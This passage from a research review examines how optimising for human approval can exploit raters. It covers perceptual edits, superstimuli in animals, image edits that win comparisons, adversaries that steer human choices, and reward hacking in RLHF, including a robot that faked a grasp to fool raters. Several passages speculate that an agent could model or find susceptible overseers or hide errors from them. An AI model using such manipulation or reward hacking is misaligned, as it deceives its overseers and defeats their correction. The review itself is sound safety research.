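| Easier and enhanced pictures | 60% | 47% |

Guessing would give 25% in both tasks. The full method also improved accuracy on colon tissue and shortened training by 20% to 23% in all three tasks, but accuracy was not statistically significantly higher than with enhancement alone. People seem to learn best when the enhancement starts strong and then fades. When the researchers shuffled the enhanced pictures so that the strongest no longer came first, the benefit shrank for moths and was no longer significant for skin lesions.

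L-WISE shows that edits computed on a network can affect people's judgements about objective facts, and that people can apply what they learn to unaltered pictures. A similar edit could presumably make a dangerous lesion look harmless, but the experiment did not test this. Talbot and colleagues found that strongly enhanced moles tended to look like smooth, uniform blobs. Such pictures may help students learn to tell moles from melanomas, but they hide how varied real moles are. The skin pictures also came mostly from people with pale skin, so what the network learned about typical melanomas could mislead students about patients with darker skin.

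### Ambiguous pictures and differences between people

To find pictures that divide viewers, some researchers have used images near the boundary where a network's classification changes. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated handwritten digits that were ambiguous to one network or that two networks classified differently, for example as 3 and 7. They analysed 116,715 answers from 246 people, after excluding another 154 who had failed attention checks. For close to 80% of the pictures, at least 80% of the answers were one of the two intended digits.

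In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did the same with generated faces meant to lie between two emotions, such as anger and fear. They kept data from 66 of 100 participants, who saw each face for 200 milliseconds and chose one of six emotions. For nearly 80% of the 1,678 faces, more than 60% of the answers were one of the two intended emotions.

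Both figures overstate how often the pictures were ambiguous, because they count any picture that nearly everyone read in one of the two intended ways, such as a plainly angry face. The experiments also don't measure error, because the pictures have no correct answer. No writer intended a 3, and no real person felt the fear shown on the generated face.

A network's boundary between two categories may also differ from people's. In *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) generated 300 pictures that ranged from mostly duck to mostly rabbit, and compared people with eight networks. The networks typically switched to "rabbit" earlier in the series and more abruptly than people did. A picture at a network's boundary may therefore look more like a duck to people.

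Fitting a network to human answers reduces this mismatch. In the digit experiment, training on the whole group's answers improved predictions by about 20 percentage points, and further training on one person's answers added about 5. For facial expressions, this further training added only 1 to 3.5 points. Most of the predictable pattern in people's answers was therefore common to many people.

Wei and colleagues then tested whether individual differences were enough to steer particular people. In the laboratory, 18 participants each judged 500 digits, and the researchers fitted a network to each person. For each of 18 pairs of participants, they generated about 180 new images meant to look like one digit to one member and a different digit to the other. The two people split between the intended digits about 3 percentage points more often than on the earlier pictures. When they split, each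 person gave the answer intended for them about 12 points more often. An agent that knew one overseer's past judgements might gain a similar small advantage on ambiguous material, but these participants were naming digits and had no reason to prefer one answer.

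## Animal and human studies of exaggerated stimuli

Most participants in the experiments on perturbed images said what a picture showed or resembled, whereas a rater judges how good it is. Research on animal behaviour is closer to rating because it measures how strongly an animal responds. Some artificial objects draw a stronger response than the natural ones they resemble, and biologists call these artificial objects superstimuli or supernormal stimuli.

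### Gull chicks and a red rod

A herring gull chick pecks at the red patch on its parent's yellow bill, and the parent brings up food. *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (Tinbergen, 1948) describes an early test by Goethe, who offered newborn chicks two stuffed gull heads, one with the patch painted over. Two of the chicks pecked 66 times at the red patch and 26 times at the other head. Niko Tinbergen later tested cardboard heads with patches of different colours. In 1950 he and Perdeck reported that chicks pecked most at an object that looked little like a gull, a thin red rod with three white rings near its tip.

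In Tinbergen's original colour experiment, chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one, although the experiment became famous as proof that they prefer red. He later attributed this result to having shown the red-patched model more often than the others, and adjusted his figures without repeating the experiment. In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) ran the experiment both with the red model shown more often and with every model shown equally often. Red was the favourite only when exposure was equal, so Tinbergen's correction was about right. The repeat also showed that extra exposure to the red model made the chicks lose interest in it disproportionately.

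The red rod's effect has been easier to confirm. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, tested 31 incubator-hatched chicks of a related species, about a day old on average, that had never seen an adult. In 30 seconds they pecked 21.7 times at the rod, 27% more than the 17.1 times they pecked at a cardboard head in profile. Tinbergen and Perdeck had suggested that the red patch looks long and narrow to a crouching chick below it, and so resembles the rod. A model of the underside of the head drew only 16.2 pecks, which counts against that idea.

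The chicks may have taken the rod for food. Ross-Smith found that they also chose food items that were red, thin or striped, as some worms are. In an earlier study by Conover and Miller, chicks called to model heads but were fairly quiet with rods, even while pecking at them vigorously. Ross-Smith could not rule out that the preference is instead an accident of how the chick's nervous system works. If the food explanation is right, the extra pecks don't mean that the rod seemed a better parent. A high rating can similarly reflect something other than the quality being rated.

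Exaggeration can also burden animals in the wild. *Families on the spot* (2009) reports that yellow-legged gulls doubled their effort in feeding the young after researchers enlarged the red spot on their partners.

### Oversized eggs

Gulls roll a displaced egg back into the nest, so researchers can place false eggs nearby and see which ones the birds retrieve. Gerard Baerends decorated about 200 false eggs for such tests in a colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling, according to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*. Ruwet (1999) recounts in *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)* that Baerends's group worked on herring gulls over twelve breeding seasons and had the birds choose between pairs of dummies.

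The gulls were more likely to retrieve larger dummies, up to twice the normal length. They also had a weaker tendency to favour the normal size, which Baerends and his colleagues attributed to fear of the largest dummies. They preferred green dummies to brown ones, although brown was close to the most common natural colour. Size, colour and speckling each added separately to an egg's appeal, and a green, densely speckled dummy 50% larger than a real egg attracted the gulls more than a real egg did.

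A superstimulus is easier to find when each feature contributes separately to the response. A search can improve size, then colour, then speckling, raising the response at each step, even though the final combination may never occur in nature. If features of an image or an answer add to its rating in a similar way, gradual training could reach an unnatural combination by improving one feature at a time.

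### Peak shift

Animals can also learn to prefer exaggerated stimuli. In 1959 Hanson trained pigeons to peck at a disc for food when it was lit at a wavelength of 550 nanometres, a yellowish green. Some groups also saw a second colour that never brought food. When he tested the pigeons on a range of colours, those trained only on 550 pecked most at that colour. Those that had learned to ignore a slightly longer wavelength, such as 560, pecked most at about 540, which had never brought them food. In this effect, called peak shift, the strongest response moves past the rewarded stimulus, away from the unrewarded one.

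Ghirlanda and Enquist, in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, explain it by how much stimuli overlap in the sense organs. They describe a stimulus $a$ by the activity $a_i$ it causes in each receptor cell, and define the overlap of two stimuli as

$$a \cdot b = \sum_i a_i b_i$$

An animal that has learned to respond to $s^+$ and not to $s^-$ should respond to a new stimulus $s$ more strongly the larger the difference

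$$\delta(s) = s\cdot s^+ - s\cdot s^-$$

As a rough illustration, suppose the overlap of two colours $d$ nanometres apart is $e^{-d^2/450}$. If food comes with 550 nm but not with 560 nm, the differences are as follows.

| Test colour (nm) | Overlap with 550 | Overlap with 560 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 530 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 540 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| 550 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 560 | 0.80 | 1.00 | −0.20 |

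The colour at 540 has less in common with the rewarded colour than 550 does, but far less in common with the unrewarded one. If the unrewarded colour is at 590 instead, the rewarded and unrewarded colours barely overlap and the peak moves only to about 549. Hanson's pigeons also shifted more when the two training colours were closer together. In *Generalization of color by chickens*, however, domestic chicks shifted less after a fine discrimination than after a coarse one, so the simple model doesn't cover every case.

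Peak shift also affects choices outside the laboratory. Male zebra finches learn what a mate looks like from their parents, whose beaks differ in colour. Ghirlanda and Enquist cite a study in which the males preferred a beak colour that differed from their father's even more than their mother's did.

### Preferences with no upper limit

The pigeons' preference in Hanson's experiment had a limit, since they pecked less at wavelengths well below 540 nm. Loudness and brightness often work differently. A change of wavelength excites some receptors more and others less, whereas a louder sound excites receptors more overall. In one experiment that Ghirlanda and Enquist discuss, rats learned to respond to noise at one level, either 78 or 87 decibels, and not at the other. Their responses rose steadily from the unrewarded level to the rewarded one and kept rising beyond it, whether the rewarded level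 was the louder or the quieter of the two.

The overlap model predicts this. Draw a straight line through the two training stimuli, as the receptors register them, with $x = 0$ at $s^-$ and $x = 1$ at $s^+$. Along that line,

$$\delta = \lVert s^+ - s^- \rVert^2\, x + \text{constant}$$

so the predicted response keeps growing past $x = 1$, until the receptors reach their limit.

Inherited preferences can be open-ended for a similar reason. Natural selection shapes an animal's reactions to what its ancestors met. If no ancestor ever met an egg twice the normal size, no bird lost offspring by preferring one, and the preference could persist unnoticed until an experimenter supplied the egg. Male grayling butterflies pursued darker dummy females more often, and ringed plovers preferred white dummy eggs with black speckles to their own brown ones. Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) reviewed the field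 in *A century of generalization* and found no difference in principle between these inherited biases and learned peak shift.

If a preference has a peak, selection stops there because further exaggeration loses approval. Without a peak, selection continues until the exaggeration takes too many resources, provokes fear or reaches a physical limit. A reward model may add an open-ended preference that raters don't have, for example by rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

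### Signals that evolve to exploit a receiver

Signals can evolve to fit a bias that their receivers already had, a process biologists call sensory exploitation. Signallers vary, and those that draw a stronger response leave more offspring. Signallers do not need to understand the receiver, so this is a natural example of blind selection on approval.

Male túngara frogs add a short suffix to their mating call. Ross-Smith recounts that females of a related species prefer calls with the suffix, although their own males never produce it, so the preference seems to be older than the signal. Mating preferences can also come from other parts of life. Females of several fish species, for example, favour red mates, possibly because red marks nutritious food.

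These signals need not harm the receiver, since a female frog still gets a mate. But some orchids attract male bees or wasps by imitating females, and the males carry pollen while trying to mate with the flowers, gaining nothing themselves. In *The evolution of imperfect floral mimicry*, Vereecken and Schiestl (2008) found that males of one bee species preferred the orchid's scent to that of local females, which makes the flower a superstimulus.

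Cuckoo chicks exploit parental care in a similar way. Ross-Smith describes their large, colourful mouths and intense calls as more stimulating to host parents than those of the hosts' own young, though she notes conflicting evidence. A cuckoo chick has only one mouth to display, whereas the hosts' own brood would have several. Kilner and colleagues reported in 1999 that the chick makes up for this with a rapid call that sounds like a whole brood of reed warblers.

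### Resistance and its price

When exploitation harms receivers, those that resist it leave more offspring. Many cuckoo hosts throw out eggs that look unlike their own. Langmore, Hunt and Kilner (2003), in *Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection of brood parasitic young*, found that superb fairy-wrens abandoned about 40% of the chicks of one cuckoo species.

Resistance also has a price, because a suspicious receiver will sometimes reject a genuine signal. Let $p$ be the share of signals that are genuine, $b$ the gain from answering a genuine one and $c$ the loss from answering a fake. Answering pays on average if

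$$p\,b > (1-p)\,c, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

If mating benefits a male bee 100 times as much as visiting a flower that mimics a female harms him, he should respond even when only about one signal in a hundred comes from a female. Exploitation can therefore last indefinitely if fakes are rare or do the victim little harm.

Several other things limit exaggeration. Elaborate signals may endanger the signaller, as when the túngara frog's suffix helps bats to find and eat the caller. The receiver's senses can also reduce the benefit of further exaggeration. Akre and colleagues (2011), in *Signal perception in frogs and bats and the evolution of mating signals*, found that females compare the number of suffixes by ratio, so a second one makes much more difference than a sixth. Extreme stimuli can frighten the receiver, as when Tinbergen, Broekhuysen and colleagues (1962), in *Egg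 Shell Removal By the Black-Headed Gull, Larus Ridibundus L*, gave gulls very large dummy eggshells. A stimulus can also lose its effect when seen too often, as red did for the chicks.

### Exaggerated and synthetic faces

The best human parallels come from faces. In *Facial shape and judgements of female attractiveness*, Perrett, May and Yoshikawa (1994) made one average face from photographs of 60 women and another from the 15 whom raters had found most attractive. They then made a third face by exaggerating the difference in shape between the two averages by half. People preferred the second face to the first, and the third to both. The preference extended beyond the average of the most attractive faces, as peak shift would predict, but one step of exaggeration can't show where it ends. The third face also doesn't exploit raters if the question is simply which face people find attractive,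 because their preference is then the correct answer.

Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, asked 223 people to rate the trustworthiness of real and AI-generated faces from 1 to 7. The synthetic faces averaged 4.82 and the real ones 4.48. The generator had been trained only to imitate photographs, and nobody had selected its faces for trustworthiness. The researchers suggested that synthetic faces seem more trustworthy because they are closer to the average face. The study used an earlier generation of image generator, found a small difference in impressions, and did not test whether people would act on that trust.

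Later work has tested judgements that have a correct answer. In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller and colleagues (2023) found that white participants judged AI-generated white faces to be real 66% of the time, compared with 51% for real white faces. Participants tended to treat good proportions and a familiar look as signs of a real person, but these were more typical of the generated faces. This is closer to a perceptual exploit than the trust ratings are, because participants were wrong about a fact and an identifiable aspect of appearance misled them. The effect arose without any optimisation for human approval.

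*Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray et al., 2025) reports that people with ordinary face-recognition ability identified 31% of generated faces as fake, while those who had first spent about five minutes learning to spot common rendering faults identified 51%. People can thus acquire some resistance far faster than a species can evolve it, though this training brought them only to about the level of guessing. It also depends on faults that newer generators may not produce.

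### Claims about food, art and media

Popular writers have extended the idea much further. In The Scientist, a writer who has published a book on supernormal stimuli links them to war, ill health and troubled romance. Scientific American's *Extreme Function* proposes a "gull chick principle" of aesthetics. These are analogies, and unlike the egg studies, they are not based on experiments that compare a natural stimulus with graded exaggerations of it.

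The evidence is better for food, but it shows a broader effect than a response to exaggerated stimuli. In a 2019 trial led by Kevin Hall, 20 adults ate about 500 kilocalories a day more on an ultra-processed diet than on a minimally processed one, although the meals offered contained the same number of calories. Faster eating and more energy per gram could explain much of that difference without any exaggerated taste. Media companies select what they show based on people's responses, which resembles training on ratings, but high engagement alone isn't enough to tell whether people responded to an exaggerated cue or to something they valued.

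### How far the comparison with raters goes

Raters can reason about what they are judging. Lee and Livesey (2018), in *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, tested how such reasoning affects judgement. Participants learned to sort pictures of nine coloured circles into two categories, one with bluer, larger circles and the other with greener, smaller ones. The researchers told them to attend to either colour or size, then tested them on a wider range of pictures. People who could use their rule throughout did best on the most extreme pictures. Among people whose rule worked on only half the trials, accuracy peaked closer to the training pictures and fell on more extreme ones, much as it does in animals.

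Explicit rules therefore replaced peak shift, but they did not lead people to favour moderate stimuli. A rule such as "bluer means category one" is easiest to apply to the bluest picture. Similarly, a rater who believes that thorough answers contain more detail might give the highest mark to an answer with excessive detail. This remains a conjecture, because the experiment measured how people sorted pictures, not whether they approved of them. Deliberation should protect raters only if they also check whether their rule still holds in extreme cases.

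Raters have other defences that gulls lack. They can compare their judgements, which exposes mistakes that only some of them make but not a bias they all share. They can also ask to see an output in another form. Developers can change the rating procedure, for instance by having raters check facts before they see the layout. New instructions can reach every rater in a day, much faster than fairy-wrens' defences, which took many generations to evolve.

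Raters have less incentive to avoid being fooled than birds that host cuckoos. A bird that raises a cuckoo loses its own brood, so natural selection acts directly against its mistake, whereas a rater who approves a bad output usually loses nothing and may never learn that it was bad. Even if raters later see through a trick, a reward model trained on their earlier votes continues to score outputs by those votes until developers collect new ones and retrain it.

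## Choice experiments: stimuli optimised to be preferred

An AI system can search for preferred images automatically, whereas biologists made superstimuli for gulls by hand. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to edit ordinary photographs so that they would win comparisons, then asked people to choose between the versions. Participants picked a product, house, hotel or job candidate, which is closer to a rater's task than naming an animal.

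### Editing photographs to win comparisons

The researchers used 100 pictures for each of the four tasks. The houses had similar prices, and the job candidates were computer-generated people. The researchers first gave an image editor, Google's Nano Banana, a simple instruction to make each picture more appealing while keeping its subject the same.

The researchers then searched for improvements on this first edit. Gemini 3 Flash, a model that takes both images and text, acted as the judge. In the basic procedure, it compared two versions of a picture and explained what would have made the loser more attractive. A language model turned these comments into new editing instructions, and the editor applied them. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded verdicts that changed with the order.

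Three search methods each ran for up to 30 rounds. VisualTextGrad (VTG) followed a critic's comments without requiring a new version to beat the old one. VisualFeedbackDescent (VFD) kept a new version only if it beat the best so far. In Competitive Visual Prompt Optimization (CVPO), three judges chose between two versions, and the best of several challengers replaced the loser.

In an online experiment, 64 people made 30 choices each. Every choice was between two of three versions: the original, the first edit and the final version. The table gives the estimated probability that people chose each version when it appeared.

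| Search method | Original | First edit | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| VTG | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| VFD | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| CVPO | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

The rows add up to about 1.5 because each figure averages two different comparisons. If $O$, $E$ and $F$ are the original, the first edit and the final version, then the final version's figure is

$$p_F = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(F \text{ over } O) + P(F \text{ over } E)\big]$$

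and the other two work the same way. Each of the three possible pairs contributes a total probability of 1, and halving the sum gives 1.5. A figure of 0.30 therefore doesn't mean that the original beat the final version 30% of the time. When people chose directly between those two, they picked the final version about 74% of the time and the original about 26%.

The first edit accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement with VFD, four-fifths with CVPO and all of it with VTG. Only VFD's final versions did significantly better than the first edits. The first edit was unoptimised only in that no judge had commented on it. Developers sometimes train image generators on human preferences, so the editor may already have learned what people tend to like.

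The images optimised for the judge also worked well on people. Nine models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also chose between the versions. With CVPO, the models' probability of choosing an image was 0.22 to 0.33 for originals and 0.67 to 0.73 for final versions. For people, it was 0.29 for originals and 0.66 for final versions, so they were about as easily swayed as the least sensitive models.

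The differences between search methods did not transfer to people. When the final images from the three methods were compared with one another, Gemini 3 Flash chose CVPO's with 76% probability and VTG's with 14%. In a separate experiment, 50 people chose them with probabilities of 52% and 51%. That experiment was too small to detect slight differences, but a gap as large as Gemini's would have been obvious. Much of the gain from the better search methods was therefore probably specific to models, as happens when a generator overoptimises against a reward model.

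### Better lighting and invented swimming pools

Cherep and colleagues used a language model to summarise what the edits changed. Houses often appeared at twilight with their windows lit. They gained lawns, patios and pools, and lost power lines and parked cars. Hotels gained plants, velvet armchairs, warm lighting and smartly dressed staff. Job candidates wore suits instead of casual clothes and smiled in modern offices. Products moved from plain backgrounds into furnished rooms, and some were open, with their contents visible.

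As with the altered animal photographs, whether these edits exploited people depends on what the choice was meant to measure. A buyer uses a photograph as evidence about a house, and dusk lighting in the photograph doesn't make the house any better. If the lighting raises the buyer's opinion of the house, the edit is a perceptual exploit.

An invented pool misleads in a different way. The buyer sees the picture correctly and reasonably prefers a house with a pool, but the pool doesn't exist. The buyer would discover this by visiting the house, but not by looking at the picture for longer. Editing out a power line similarly hides a real drawback. Some edits could help buyers, such as showing a wallet open so they can see its compartments, provided the editor hasn't made the compartments up.

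The researchers acknowledge that the line between presentation and substance can be "fuzzy", and that added amenities could give people a rational reason to choose an image. They checked that the subjects stayed recognisable by asking people to match originals with their CVPO versions. Two people matched each pair, and both got it wrong for only 11 of the 400 pairs, ten of which showed job candidates. This is a weak test of faithfulness, because a house with an added pool is still easy to match to its original.

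The human experiments did not test changes in lighting separately from added objects, so they can't show how much of the preference was perceptual. The effect was largest for job candidates, whose original images had choice probabilities of only 0.14 to 0.19, compared with 0.35 to 0.42 for products. Clothes and a smile may affect an interviewer's impression, but they are poor evidence of how well someone would do most jobs.

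### Evening out the presentation

If presentation drives a preference, making two pictures more alike in presentation should weaken it. Cherep and colleagues tested this with a method they call image normalisation. Before each choice, a model received both pictures and an instruction to even out visual differences irrelevant to the task. It did this three times in a row.

The table gives the researchers' regression estimates of how often people preferred the optimised picture to the original. The estimates without normalisation come from the 64-person experiment, and those with normalisation come from a separate 40-person experiment.

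| Task | Without normalisation | After three passes |
|---|---|---|
| Job candidates | 83% | 58% |
| Houses | 76% | 57% |
| Hotels | 72% | 57% |
| Products | 66% | 50% |

Normalisation removed most of the optimised pictures' advantage, but it didn't necessarily make people's choices more accurate. It moved the optimised pictures back towards their originals, but it also gave the originals some of the optimised features. If both pictures end up showing a pool that neither house has, a buyer no longer has a reason to favour either picture, but both are misleading. The method could also erase real differences, and the experiment had no independent measure of which option was better.

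Models' preferences were also more even after three passes than after one, though the models still somewhat preferred the optimised versions. Their verdicts also changed more often with the order of the pictures, which suggests that they found the normalised pairs harder to tell apart.

### Steering choices with a learned model of people

Optimisation can also influence choices through the timing of events. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) fitted a neural network to records of people performing a task. They used reinforcement learning to train a second network, the adversary, to steer the first towards a chosen behaviour, then tested the adversary on new participants. The first network had the same role as a reward model.

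In one task, participants repeatedly chose between two squares and learned after each choice whether it had earned a reward. The adversary tried to make them favour one square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over 100 choices. It set the rewards for both squares before each choice, so it couldn't withhold a reward in response to that choice.

The adversary put rewards on the target when the participant was likely to choose it, and on the other square when the participant was unlikely to choose that one. Suppose a participant has only a 5% chance of trying the other square again right after trying it without success. If the adversary places all 25 of that square's rewards at such moments, the participant will find about one of them.

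The researchers fitted the network to data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others. These 157 participants chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that might be expected from equal rewards. The network had chosen the target 76.4% of the time when tested against the adversary.

An accurate model of people was important. The researchers also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard formula for learning from rewards. This adversary achieved only 58% against the network fitted to people. A strategy that exploits one learner can lose most of its effect on another, much as an image perturbation may fail to transfer.

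The second task tested self-control. Participants saw 350 shapes and had to press a key for the 90% that meant "go" but do nothing for the rest. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, which it chose without access to the participant's responses. It spread the "no-go" shapes through the task but put more of them near the end, when people had tended to make more mistakes. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The difference is reliable but amounts to about two extra errors in 350 trials. The analysis left out anyone who made 32 or more errors.

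In the third task, participants played ten rounds of an investment game. In each round they received 20 units and decided how many to send to the adversary. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the adversary chose what share to return. One adversary, trained to maximise its own earnings, exploited participants' trust by repaying generously early on and then cutting repayments sharply. It returned nothing in the last round, and it earned significantly more from its 209 participants than a player that repaid at random. Another adversary, trained with the same method to equalise earnings, reduced the gap between the two players.

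None of these experiments exploited perception. In the first task, participants responded sensibly to the rewards they saw but didn't know about the ones they had missed. They were like a rater who sees a clean log and can't tell that an assistant has suppressed an error. The tasks were also very simple, each choice involved less than a dollar, and the adversary controlled nearly all the relevant information. An overseer who can inspect other evidence should be harder to steer.

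A larger competition used the same kind of reward task. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* compares reward schedules based on mathematical models with schedules based on psychological principles. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition*, the mathematical models could bias choices more effectively. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* explains that the competition recruited 3,521 people, each of whom faced one algorithm. One algorithm rewarded the favoured side in a regular pattern, with gradually longer gaps between rewards, and suspended the pattern when the participant switched sides.

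Some people may be easier to steer than others. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues fitted very small networks to behaviour in the first two kinds of task. The networks' description of a person's ordinary behaviour predicted how strongly an adversary would disrupt parts of it, with a correlation of −0.60. The researchers propose using such networks to detect manipulation early, but an agent could presumably use the same information to find susceptible overseers.

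Covert influence can be much weaker than open persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied 3,160 people who used a custom-built chatbot. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic arose naturally. This shifted opinion on a specific proposal by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted another group by 21 points. About 40% of the covert group never encountered the topic in their conversations, but low exposure explains only part of the difference. On a broader scale of attitudes, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.068 after adjustment for exposure, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. The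 covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. The experiment tested arguments, so it can't show how well a hidden visual exploit would work. Raters also look at every output they judge, so an exploit aimed at them would not depend on a suitable topic coming up.

### How well models predict human reactions

An agent that optimises its outputs for human approval without testing them on people needs to predict how people will react. Gemini 3 Flash predicted human taste well enough to help find edits that people liked, but not well enough to tell which search method produced the images they would prefer. Other tests of models have also given mixed results.

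*Seeing Is Not Perceiving* (Tsai and Lai, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024, and GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, could reproduce six published effects from visual marketing. Each simulated participant received an age, gender and location, looked at an image and gave ratings. Each simulation had as many participants as the original study, between 69 and 220.

Both models identified the relevant features, such as whether a logo was round or angular, but neither reproduced more than two of the six effects. Like people, GPT-5.4-mini rated a product with a round logo as more comfortable and a more vividly coloured product as larger. GPT-4o-mini reproduced only the finding that descriptive logos make a brand seem more authentic. It also reversed the effect of logo shape, rating a sofa with an angular logo as more comfortable, with the explanation that the shape suggested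 better support.

The models did better when the researchers gave them the results of the original studies. GPT-5.4-mini then reproduced six of seven measured outcomes, and GPT-4o-mini reproduced three. Since the prompt contained the answer, this tests whether a model can apply a known result. An agent could also look up published research, but that would not help it predict reactions that nobody has studied.

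Both models are small, so larger ones may predict people better. The comparison also uses six published findings as the standard, and some of those may not hold up in new samples. A more basic problem is that the simulated participants were too alike. Before they received the research results, their ratings varied less than half as much as people's. Giving them different ages and genders didn't fix this, so these models would be poor at predicting how a particular overseer might differ from the average.

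Models often do better at predicting general judgements of image quality. *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (2026) compared six models with human judgements of images made from ten scenes. A GPT model agreed best with people on overall preference, with a correlation of 0.86, but no model did consistently well on every aspect of quality. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), a model's ratings of generated images correlated with human ratings at 0.57 to 0.70, about as well as people's ratings correlated with one another. But the model was too lenient about visible flaws such as unreadable text and misaligned layouts. An agent relying on this model's judgement could leave in flaws that a rater would notice.

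Predictions can also fail for a different group of people or kind of image. *TASTE* (2026) tested whether existing scoring models could predict designers' choices between AI-generated graphic designs. The best specialised scorer, trained on more than 640,000 human comparisons of AI-generated images, was right only 54.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Image generators also learn something about human perception without being prompted for judgements. Many learn to recover a picture from a noisy copy, and their errors tend to be larger for pictures that don't fit what they have learned. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026) used this error to test 25 open image and video generators, including several versions of Stable Diffusion and FLUX, as well as Qwen-Image, Wan, CogVideoX, LTX-Video and HunyuanVideo.

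The study compared original pictures with altered ones. In 140 photographs of faces, Fukiage turned the eyes and mouth upside down. People find the result grotesque in an upright face but barely notice it when the whole face is upside down, an effect known as the Thatcher illusion. In computer-generated scenes, the changes made shadows, reflections or the direction of light inconsistent. If $L$ is a generator's average error on a picture, its reaction to a change is

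$$u = L(\text{altered}) - L(\text{original})$$

A positive value means the altered picture fits less well with what the generator has learned. Fukiage compared these values with the drop in naturalness ratings from 143 people for faces and 105 for scenes. The highest correlation was 0.84 for faces and 0.64 for scenes, and the medians across the 25 generators were 0.75 and 0.33. Like people, the better generators were much more sensitive to altered features in upright faces than in inverted ones.

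Some generators agreed closely with people without being trained on human preferences. Stable Diffusion 1.5 reached a correlation of 0.83 for faces. Models can therefore learn some human perceptual biases from pictures alone. But the generators reacted only weakly to reflections of the wrong colour, which people found very unnatural. Larger generators were more sensitive to altered reflections but did not agree better with people about them.

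This knowledge would be hard to use in a search for outputs that people approve of. The error on a single picture depends heavily on the picture's complexity, so it had little relation to how natural people found the picture, with median correlations between −0.20 and 0.24. The method worked only for carefully matched pairs, and it measured naturalness rather than preference. For many kinds of output, an agent would still need human reactions to correct its predictions. Dezfouli and colleagues considered it impractical to train their adversary directly on people because the training needed too many trials, but a public service that records millions of votes could supply far more reactions than a laboratory can.

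## Training experiments: what models learn from human approval

A simulated robot hand is probably the clearest case of training that produced a perceptual exploit. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the training method, an early form of RLHF that OpenAI developed with DeepMind. People repeatedly chose between two short clips of a robot. The system kept requesting choices throughout training, concentrating on the pairs where it was least certain of the answer. One simple robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour. Christiano, Leike and colleagues relied on people without expert knowledge in the paper behind the method, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*.

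Another robot had to grasp an object. It instead held its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be grasping. A flat picture makes this mistake easy. If a hand of width $w$ is at distance $z$ from the camera, its width on the screen is

$$w_{\text{screen}} = \frac{f\,w}{z}$$

where $f$ depends on the camera. A hand anywhere on the line from the camera to the object will overlap the object on the screen, so its apparent size is one of the few clues to its distance. A hand 10% closer to the camera than the object looks only about 11% larger than it would beside the object, which a rater could easily miss.

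OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth, and says this fixed the problem. The raters had heard no argument, and a change in presentation corrected them, so this was a perceptual exploit, though it depended on a missing viewpoint. Asking for new choices throughout training evidently didn't prevent it, since every new clip lacked the same depth cue. The false grasp is also an example of blind selection. OpenAI's account gives no figures for how often people chose the false grasp before or after the change.

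### What image generators learn from preference scores

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a small image generator, Janus-Pro, on several automatic scores. One of these, HPS, comes from a reward model trained on people's choices between images. Training on HPS produced vivid backgrounds and striking colours, but the pictures became over-saturated and matched the requests less well. Soon after 1,200 training steps, their scores on other measures collapsed. Training on the score from an object detector, which checks whether the requested things are present, produced plainer scenes with the objects in the middle. The strong colours therefore came from the preference score, not from reinforcement learning in general.

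Other faults appeared whichever score the researchers used. Tennis rackets were bent, people had extra limbs, and one human body had merged with a bear's head. To find out why training allowed this, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images in which people had judged one image distorted and the other not. HPS scored the undistorted image higher in 108 pairs (53%), barely better than chance. A second score, meant to predict how beautiful people find an image, did so in only 84 (42%).

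Human labellers had marked these distortions, so the distortions exploit a weakness in reward models that the labellers did not share. Training may also have preserved old faults more than it created new ones. On one benchmark, the generator's realism score rose from 0.36 before training to 0.45 after training on HPS. With an added penalty for distortions, realism reached 0.58, but the beauty score fell from 0.61 to 0.55.

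Other generators have picked up habits of style and content. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) found that optimising a score for beauty with either of two training methods made images converge on similar styles, backgrounds and sunlight. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), a generator began adding people nobody had requested, because the reward model scored such images higher. It also drifted towards anime and illustration when the request didn't specify a realistic style. A preference score that wasn't used in training rose at first, then stalled or fell.

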